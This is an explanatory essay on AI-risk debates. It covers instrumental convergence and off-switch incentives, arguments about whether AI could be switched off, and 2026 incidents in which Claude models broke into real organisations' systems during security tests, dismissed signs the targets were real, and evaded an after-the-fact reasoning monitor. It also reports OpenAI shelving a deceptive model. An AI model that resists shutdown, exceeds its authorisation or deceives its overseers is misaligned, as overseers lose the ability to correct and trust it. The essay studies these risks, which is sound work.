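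The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation, but later than many people in the field do. In a November 2026 debate, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

### Replies to "not yet"

Some of these weaknesses may not last. In the Artificial Analysis tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4% of the questions it could not answer correctly, so next-word prediction does not inevitably lead to frequent guessing. On METR's test-design task, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

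Small gains in reliability can also have large effects on long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any error ruins the task. It then completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 increases its chance of finishing a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. This model is rough, since real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, but it shows how a system could go from usually failing to usually succeeding without a dramatic breakthrough.

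Naam's comparison is harder to dismiss, because it concerns real work and covers growth as well as the current level. One criticism Naam lists is that some of the tasks may be impossible. If 15% of them were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so the measured horizon could be very short even for a capable agent. Another is that Anthropic may be well ahead of the companies in the data. Neither criticism obviously accounts for a gap of more than thirtyfold. METR's horizons therefore seem to describe well-specified, checkable tasks, and performance on ordinary research work seems considerably worse. Epoch AI also warns that the faster progress it has found since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

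The argument from slow adoption doesn't cover AI companies. Hospitals and banks may take decades to reorganize around AI, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that already carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. If AI speeds up AI research, systems could become far more capable before most of the economy has adopted the current ones.

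There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that progress at the company was about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Outsiders cannot check much of the basis for METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR (2026) also evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

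Forecasts of AI progress can also be too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's tasks by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, up from about five, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Forecasts about METR's tasks can also be too low while forecasts about real work are too high.

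A distant date justifies waiting only if preparation would be quick. The AI researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a reply that it is more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there. If full automation arrives in 2040 and making it safe takes 15 years, the work should have started in 2025, but if it takes five, the work could start in 2035. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and a person who shares Erdil's 20% estimate for the years before 2029 has a reason to start now either way.

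The computer scientist Michael Littman has objected that early safety work is like designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. The objection was stronger when no system resembled the ones people feared. Researchers can now test safety methods on agents that use tools and work for hours, though the methods might not carry over to much more capable systems.

A sound rebuttal of "it's just autocomplete" supports claim 1, but it doesn't show whether AI will pursue goals that conflict with human interests or whether people could stop it. Claude worked on the invariant subspace problem without posing a threat to anyone, and a 27-hour task in METR's tests is still one that a person assigned. If the invented skeptic in the worked example had started with only 0.3 for claim 1, raising that to 0.9 would triple the final product, from about 0.04% to 0.11%.

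## Does an AI need desires to be dangerous, and could we switch it off?

Some people dispute claim 2 of the AI risk argument, that some highly capable AI will pursue goals over long periods. They object that a machine could outperform people at everything and still want nothing. They often add that a machine only does what people program it to do, and that someone can always turn it off.

### Intelligence without ambition

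LeCun traces the human drive for control to evolution. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence is a means of achieving goals and does not supply the goals. In their view, people associate intelligence with dominance because cleverness helped their primate ancestors gain social rank and have offspring, but AI systems have no such history. Zador and LeCun also cite Asian elephants. The females cooperate closely and show no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. The males are presumably no smarter than the females, so intelligence can't explain the difference.

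The psychologist Steven Pinker writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an essay adapted from a 2018 book. He thinks a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, cartoon creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat. He also rejects stories in which an AI told to make paper clips turns everything on Earth into them. He argues that a machine clever enough to do that would also understand that nobody wanted it, because weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he asked why an AI system would want to disable its safeguards.

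Pinker's argument seems right as a criticism of killer-robot films, since being good at solving problems doesn't imply a lust for power. But his question about safeguards can be answered without appealing to a lust for power.

### Why a goal could be enough

"Desire" can mean a feeling, such as a craving or a fear of death, or it can mean goal-directed behavior, which is choosing actions for their expected results. A navigation app picks the fastest route and switches to another if a road closes, though nobody thinks it feels a desire to arrive. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio focuses on a system's abilities and goals, not on whether it is conscious.

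Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same subgoals. Swoboda and colleagues list the usual ones as self-preservation, gaining resources, improving one's own thinking and keeping one's goals unchanged. Self-preservation is the easiest to show with numbers. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 if it finishes a task and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a probability *p* that someone will shut it down first. Its expected reward is:

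- 1 − *p* if it allows shutdown
- 1 if it prevents shutdown

Suppose a robot will complete its task unless someone switches it off, and there is a 5% chance that someone will. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 95% to 100%. This doesn't depend on the robot fearing death, and it holds whether the task is fetching coffee or curing a disease.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online argument in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the coffee example against LeCun and Zador. Russell said that if the robot also had a button that disabled the human, the best plan for getting the coffee would include pressing it. He called this "a simple mathematical observation". Zador replied that this was a solution only in the way that 642 and −638 are a solution to "find two numbers that add up to 4".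 It satisfies the conditions, but many other solutions are more natural.

Both are right about the mathematics. Russell's conclusion follows from his assumptions, and each of them could be false of a real system.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The system compares where its actions lead | It may never consider whether to prevent shutdown |
| Only finishing the task counts | With a penalty *k* for resisting, allowing shutdown is better whenever *k* is larger than *p* |
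| Resistance always works | If it works with probability *q*, and failure means certain shutdown, resisting pays only when *q* is larger than 1 − *p* |
| The task is still unfinished | The robot gains nothing by staying on |
| A person's decision to press the switch says nothing about what that person wants | The robot may do better by leaving the switch alone |

Zador's main practical point was that attacking people is risky because they would retaliate. The third row shows how much this matters. When *p* is 0.05, a robot should resist only if it has more than a 95% chance of success, so a weak system has good reason to submit. That reason disappears as the system becomes more capable. It is also weaker when shutdown is very likely anyway. If *p* is 0.9, a 10% chance of success is enough to break even. Good behavior by a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a much stronger one with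 the same goal would behave.

LeCun first replied to Russell that the robot's interest in survival ends once the coffee arrives. That is true of a task with an end, but it wouldn't be true of an instruction to make as much money as possible on the stock market, an example another participant raised.

### What if the machine is unsure what people want?

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues changed the last assumption in the table. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) classifies this as a game of incomplete information, because the person knows how much the action is worth and the robot doesn't.

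Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a box of old papers. It estimates a 70% chance that its owner would be glad, an outcome worth 10, and a 30% chance that the papers matter, which would make throwing them out worth −10.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Throw them out at once | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

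Waiting is better by 3, because the owner will stop the robot only if the papers matter. The general formula for the advantage of waiting is:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here *U* is the value of the action to the person, π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. If the person always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

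But people make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether or not the papers matter, waiting is worth 7 − 10*e*, so the robot should wait only if *e* is below 30%. If the robot is 99% sure that the owner would be glad, that threshold falls to 1%. (In the published model, which is more realistic, the person errs mostly when little is at stake.) So a confident robot has little reason to defer to a fallible person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. A far more capable AI might be in the car's position, with adults in the toddler's.

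Designers can't solve this just by making the robot less certain about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also assumed that the robot could learn what the person wanted only by seeing whether they used the off switch. If it had another way to find out, it might disable the switch, learn the answer and then decide for itself.

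Another assumption of the game is that the robot aims to serve the person, so the result describes a kind of machine that would leave its off switch alone but doesn't show how to train one. Skeptics tend to think developers could give a robot this aim without much trouble, while people worried about AI risk tend to think that is the hard part.

### Does AI only do what people program it to do?

This was a fair description of older software, which followed rules engineers had written. The World Economic Forum (2026) quotes Bengio comparing deep learning to raising a young animal. People choose a tiger cub's experiences, but they don't know whether it will grow up to be friendly or dangerous. Similarly, engineers decide how a model learns without directly deciding what it will do in each situation.

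The comparison leaves out an advantage developers have over tiger keepers. LeCun pointed out in the 2019 debate that people can influence a child or a company only from outside, through education and laws, but can change a machine's objective directly. He has also proposed a different kind of AI. In a post quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he says AI systems should be able to do nothing except fulfill the goals people give them, within safety guardrails they must obey "by construction". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects such systems to be about as safe as airplanes.

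That is a plan for future systems, so it can't show that existing models are safe. It also relies on someone writing the right guardrails, because a machine built to obey them would still obey them only as written. Bengio imagines giving an AI a main goal along with an approximate statement of what it must not do. This works if the goal is easy to reach within the limits, but if it is hard, the AI has to search for a way to satisfy both. That search is likely to find loopholes, much as a company's lawyers look for ways to raise profits without breaking the letter of the law.

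LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from Facebook's experience with maximizing clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped doing this several years earlier, which showed that people can change a bad objective when problems appear. Russell answered that Facebook had changed the objective because it was wrong, and that by then the company had built it into a system connected to billions of people. Both points are true, but the two disagree about whether people could still correct the first serious mistake with a far more capable system. Bengio, summing up the debate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept even the remaining risk of extinction.

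The objection assumes that AI has no desires, and Bengio proposes building it that way on purpose. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he was "quite confident" that people could build a safe and useful superhuman system that answers questions and has no goals. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 he was "very confident" that AI without hidden goals was possible. The FAQ also explains that this might not be enough, because someone can easily turn such a system into an agent by writing software that asks it what to do next and then does it. The program Auto-GPT did this with ChatGPT.

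### Do real systems maximize anything?

A robot that values only finishing its task is a simplification that makes the mathematics easier. People often pursue goals without trying to make success as certain as possible. Someone who wants coffee, for example, will usually give up if the café is closed. Models trained on many kinds of task may pursue goals the same way. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry's short answer is "nothing much". LeCun has argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, since orangutans are intelligent and have goals but don't try to dominate one another.

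The evolutionary argument also has a weakness, because AI systems do go through a kind of selection. Developers keep the versions that perform well and drop the rest. Boudry disagrees with a group of biologists and AI scholars who warned about "Evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Selection does not have to produce ambition. Breeders have made dogs more docile than wolves, and AI companies have commercial reasons to make their systems docile too. But developers who reward a model for finishing difficult tasks may also be selecting for persistence.

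Developers could also reward the robot for accepting shutdown, but a simple reward is awkward to set. Suppose the robot in the earlier calculation gets a reward *r* whenever someone shuts it down. If *r* is less than 1, it still does better by preventing shutdown, and if *r* is more than 1, it does best by getting itself shut down immediately. It is indifferent only when *r* is exactly 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that earlier research on the problem had achieved indifference at best. Penalizing resistance works better in theory, as the second row of the first table shows, but developers would have to recognize every form that resistance could take. Besides disabling the switch, a capable system might talk someone out of pressing it or leave a copy running elsewhere.

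The skeptic's most interesting answer is that language models may learn human norms from their training text. A commenter on AI Impacts' list of arguments wrote that the worry about misaligned goals was more compelling when understanding language seemed hard. Today's models understand human motives fairly well, and companies train them to work as assistants. This supports Pinker's point about paper clips, because a model that can explain why nobody wants a planet of paper clips is unlikely to make one through a misunderstanding.

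An AI may still do something that it knows people don't want. Bengio separates understanding an instruction from acting on it, and gives the example of corporations, which find loopholes in laws they understand perfectly well. An AI that learns norms against murder from people could also pick up their fear of death. Bengio expects that an AI made in the human image would certainly have a goal of self-preservation. Researchers need experiments to find out which human traits a model acquires and whether they last through later training, because neither side can settle these questions by describing an ideal agent.

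### Can people always turn it off?

In a 1951 radio talk, Turing raised the idea of keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn off the computers. By 2023, Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, mostly because of malicious use. Pinker's example is HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which an astronaut disables with a screwdriver. Pinker advises against building a malevolent computer that nobody could tamper with.

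Swoboda and colleagues examine a fuller version of the argument, which draws on an essay by the AI researcher Blake Richards and three coauthors. In this version, a superintelligent AI would have reason to keep people alive because it would need them to supply its electricity and chips, much as people need plants to produce oxygen. The AI could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and people would have many chances to stop before building one. They could also refuse to connect AI to weapons of mass destruction.

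Swoboda and colleagues think people would have little chance of switching off a superintelligence. It could earn money in financial markets, break into computer systems, and copy itself to many places before anyone acted. Their argument relies heavily on defining a superintelligence as something that greatly outperforms people in almost every area, including planning and persuasion. A skeptic can accept all of this and still answer that people would have switched off a weaker predecessor first.

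Swoboda and colleagues agree that the period before superintelligence is a more promising time to act. The advice not to build a superintelligence is sound, but to follow it, people would have to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous, and new abilities have often appeared in models without warning. Every competing developer would also have to agree to stop. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, no leading laboratory joined.

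An AI might not need to resist being switched off. Bengio lists people's dependence on the services an AI provides as one obstacle. If a hospital or an electricity grid ran on an AI, the people in charge might refuse to turn it off because doing so would cause immediate harm, even if they suspected something was wrong. Bengio also mentions that an AI could gain power too quickly or subtly for people to notice, and that software is easy to copy.

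As a fallback, LeCun proposes another machine designed only to neutralize dangerous AI, which he thinks would always beat a general-purpose system with similar computing power. Bengio agrees that safe AI could help with defense, but points out that people would have to make the defender safe first. LeCun also argues that because a virus can kill a person despite having no intelligence, a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to simpler attackers too. Bengio uses the same example to argue that an AI wouldn't have to be better than people at everything to destroy them.

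### What happened in the 2026 cybersecurity tests?

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. Each test asked the model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), came out in July. It described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to have thought the real systems were part of a simulation.

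Anthropic judged the models more harshly in its September assessment. It concluded that they had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite clear signs that they were real. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs, the model more often acknowledged that it might cause real harm, but it still went ahead unless the evidence was unambiguous.

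This fits the standard reply in an important respect, because the models did harm through the steps they took to finish an assigned task. At one point Claude Mythos 5 needed something that cost money, so it looked for money, a small example of acquiring resources as a subgoal. Nobody had programmed that step, and it doesn't require greed. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination with other AI agents and no attempt to conceal what the models had done. The incidents are therefore evidence that AI can do harm without malice, but they don't support the idea that it wants power for its own sake.

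The models in these incidents didn't act as if they cared only about finishing their tasks, either. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, although in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it lacked permission. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task and broke into outside systems only after finding no way to quit. The incidents did not test whether a model would resist being turned off.

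LeCun blames rogue agents on leaks in sandboxes, the sealed-off systems in which developers run tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). The incidents don't seem to have made him more worried, since *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported his lack of concern that same week. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But a leak explains how the models could reach real systems, not why they continued when the evidence suggested that the systems were real. It also doesn't explain a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorized actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

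These cases have limits as evidence. The tests told the models to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, so the company thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of one test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Claude Mythos 5 hid none of its actions, but when researchers questioned it, it was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic was also judging its own models, though it has given METR access to investigate independently.

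Schmidt asked whether people would notice, and in this case Anthropic discovered the break-ins only later, by searching its records, although the test runs had lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. One break-in took place in January and was discovered in August. When Anthropic then tried several monitoring systems on the transcripts, its newest live monitors caught the behavior reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to conclude that the targets were simulated.

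## Are human misuse and present harms the real risk?

In the 2026 cybersecurity tests, people had told the models to attack something. A criminal could do the same, and many skeptics think such misuse is the danger that matters. Others would rather deal with the harm AI already does, or with problems such as climate change. Still others think companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

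Critics often combine these objections but emphasize different ones. Schmidt is mostly worried about malicious use. Mitchell put present harms first when she said talk of extinction "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would focus on misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. Gebru sees the warnings as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues collected these remarks from the press. The view that other global problems matter more is common among the public, and 36% of the Americans who disagreed with the CAIS statement in 2023 gave a reason of this kind. It also has well-placed supporters. The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes critics in the *Washington Post* who complained that people worried about AI obsess "over one kind of catastrophe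 to the exclusion of many others".

Objections about misuse, present harms and other global problems are about which risks matter most, and they don't refute any of the five claims. Calling the warnings hype is a claim about motives, which could be true of every AI company even if the danger were real.

### Why misuse can look more likely

Misuse requires fewer assumptions than an AI takeover because a person supplies the goal. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-design AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent.

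AI could also greatly increase the number of people who are able to do such harm. If each of *n* people would carry out an attack with probability *p*, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly pathogen if they could. If only 10,000 specialists have the skill, the chance that at least one of them does it is about 0.1%. If an AI model gives 50 million people the same skill, the chance is over 99%. These figures are invented, and an attack would not necessarily cause extinction, since the pathogen might fail or health authorities might contain it. Very few attackers want to kill everyone, including themselves. So a person could reasonably think that misuse is more likely than misalignment to kill millions of people, but less likely to cause extinction.

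Swoboda and colleagues also reconstruct a broader version, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. Its premises are that AI threatens humanity's existence only through some human failing, such as malice, carelessness or a willingness to believe exaggerated claims, and that society has good reasons to correct those failings anyway. Its conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on studying how a superintelligent AI might take over.

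Swoboda and colleagues mainly reply that the argument depends on what counts as a human failing. If the term covers handing too much research to AI systems, or combining two harmless discoveries without noticing the danger, then almost any technological disaster results from human failings, and the first premise is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do. To make it useful, someone has to identify which failings would let an AI take over, and that requires studying takeovers. This seems right, since an engineer told to be careful with an off switch still needs to know how a model might get around it. But Swoboda and colleagues accept that correcting ordinary human failings would reduce many serious risks from AI.

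### Shared causes and real conflicts

The same abilities often contribute to both dangers. A model that can find flaws in software can help a thief, and it can also use those flaws to escape a test environment. Some precautions overlap as well. Guarding a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) makes it harder for criminals to steal the model and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Present harms may matter for survival too. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from today's systems can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country full of false health information would probably handle a severe pandemic badly.

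Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call the apparent scarcity false. People can care about both, but foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time.

The best way to spend that dollar depends on how much of a risk it would remove, as well as on the size of the risk. The invented skeptic in the worked example gave the catastrophe a probability of about 0.11%. If the catastrophe is extinction, that is an expected loss of about 9 million lives out of 8 billion. If a million dollars of safety research removed one part in 100,000 of that risk, it would save about 90 lives on average, and a vaccination program that saved 200 for the same money would be the better choice. If it removed one part in 10,000, the research would save about 900. Nobody can measure this effect to within a factor of ten, so two people with the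 same risk estimate can disagree about priorities without either making a mistake. The calculation leaves out future generations, whom many people concerned about AI risk would count.

Some policies help against one danger and make another worse.

| Policy | How it could help | How it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model for anyone to download | Outsiders can check it for bias and dangerous behavior, and no single company controls it | Criminals can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw it |
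| Stop AI development | Researchers get more time to work on misalignment | An authoritarian state might build powerful AI first |
| Regulate only the largest models | The law covers the systems most likely to escape control | Smaller models can go on doing harm |
| Remove biased and toxic text from training data | Models discriminate less | The effort may do little about misalignment |

Open release can help against misuse by preventing a government or company from keeping a powerful system to itself, but it also makes misuse easier by giving terrorists access to the same system.

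Politicians and companies already face such choices. In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, partly because he thought it overlooked smaller, specialized models that could do as much damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants to slow AI development but opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if that failed. Both accept that misaligned AI is dangerous, but Lifland thinks researchers are many years from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, while Amodei thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

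### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already doing harm. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about a future catastrophe makes people worry less about present harms. It reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

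The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

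The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines, in points on each scale.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

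Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the researchers also reported stricter figures that correct for this. Only the effects of +0.28, +0.25 and +0.18 clearly passed. The existential headlines therefore made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. In February they also made it seem more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what would be expected if they distracted people from such harm.

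Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed the stricter standard (corrected *p* = 0.051). The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The June estimate was +0.11 (*p* = 0.45), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. A distraction effect could still exist, but the June result makes one larger than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale unlikely. The impact question may also be a poor measure, because participants rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which is strange if they took extinction literally.

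No other team seems to have repeated the experiments. They don't justify treating the matter as closed, as some of the concerned have done, or describing the distraction claim as simply untrue, as *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* does. Reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for several years, and critics worry about more than readers. An editor who puts extinction on the front page must move another story inside, even if every reader would have worried about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, accepts the result as evidence about individuals but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was also careful, saying in UZH News, a University of Zurich publication, that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of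 present problems.

The evidence about institutions is weaker and mixed. Swoboda and colleagues note that the governor who vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill signed several others on deepfakes, and that President Biden's executive order on AI addressed bias, fraud and job losses. They also cite research finding that AI ethics organizations continued to receive funding. But public interest in every aspect of AI grew after ChatGPT came out, so attention to present harms could have risen and still been lower than it would have been without the talk of extinction.

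A UK House of Lords committee called fears of human extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view and adds that poorer countries have the most to lose if wealthy ones set the agenda. It gives misinformation in Kenya as an example of harm that has already happened. A survey of American and British readers can't settle that objection.

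### Is it hype?

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, makes the most detailed case that human misuse and present harms are the real risk in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). In the 1950s, tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead avoided regulation by drawing attention to a much larger future danger, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. Some executives signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause but didn't pause their own work. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction from AI and praised the industry's voluntary rules. According to Kayser-Bril, she later pushed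 to weaken the EU's AI Act.

Swoboda and colleagues use the tobacco comparison to argue the opposite. Companies usually play down the dangers of their products, because people who fear a product tend to demand regulation. In 2024, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI's employment agreements discouraged staff from taking safety concerns to regulators, which a company would be unlikely to do if it wanted to publicize the dangers. Swoboda and colleagues also think the success of ChatGPT explains the rise in AI investment more simply than talk of extinction does.

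The order of events in Brussels fits Kayser-Bril's account, but it also fits a simpler one in which politicians were impressed by ChatGPT, heard the warnings and separately came under pressure to help European companies compete. Even if he is right that the warnings helped the industry, they may still be true, because companies can profit from fear of real dangers, as burglar alarm makers do.

A listener should still discount a warning from someone who profits from giving it. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. They also think a company would have a 90% chance of issuing a warning if the danger were real and an 80% chance if it were not, because warnings are good publicity. By Bayes' rule, the company's warning should raise their estimate only to about 11%. A scientist who doesn't profit from warning people might have a 60% chance of issuing the same warning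 if the danger were real and a 20% chance if it were not, so the scientist's warning would raise the estimate to 25%.

Many of the people who warn about extinction are in the scientist's position. The signers of the CAIS statement included academics, politicians and philanthropists as well as executives. Hinton said he left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Such people may have reputations or grants at stake, but they don't earn more when a company sells more AI.

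### What the companies did in late 2026

Two decisions are a better test of sincerity than speeches, because both involved some sacrifice. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a high level of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within what it was authorized to do and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

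On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Pretraining would begin in January instead of November, or later if the company was still not satisfied with its progress on safety. He said no incident had prompted the delay and the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical employees moved from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve its successors.

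People who take the warnings seriously can point out that a company interested only in sales would have released the OpenAI model. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, which doesn't look much like a publicity campaign. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Employees have expressed similar fears without speaking for their companies. In July, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. Employees often own shares, so they are not neutral, but it is hard to see how a slowdown would make them richer.

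Skeptics can answer that these sacrifices were small. OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available for outside testing that same fall. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market launch on record 11 days before announcing the delay, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A one-day rise can have many causes, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

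Karpf (2026) had taken a more moderate skeptical view in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, after an earlier essay by Amodei. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. One proposal was to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Karpf expects such evaluators to end up looking for jobs there, and argues that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them.

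Some of the harshest criticism of the delay has come from people who think the danger is real. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. A six-week delay can have such a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if the company kept to it as AI took over AI research. In the group's model, it would then postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometers per hour when the only safe choice is to stop.

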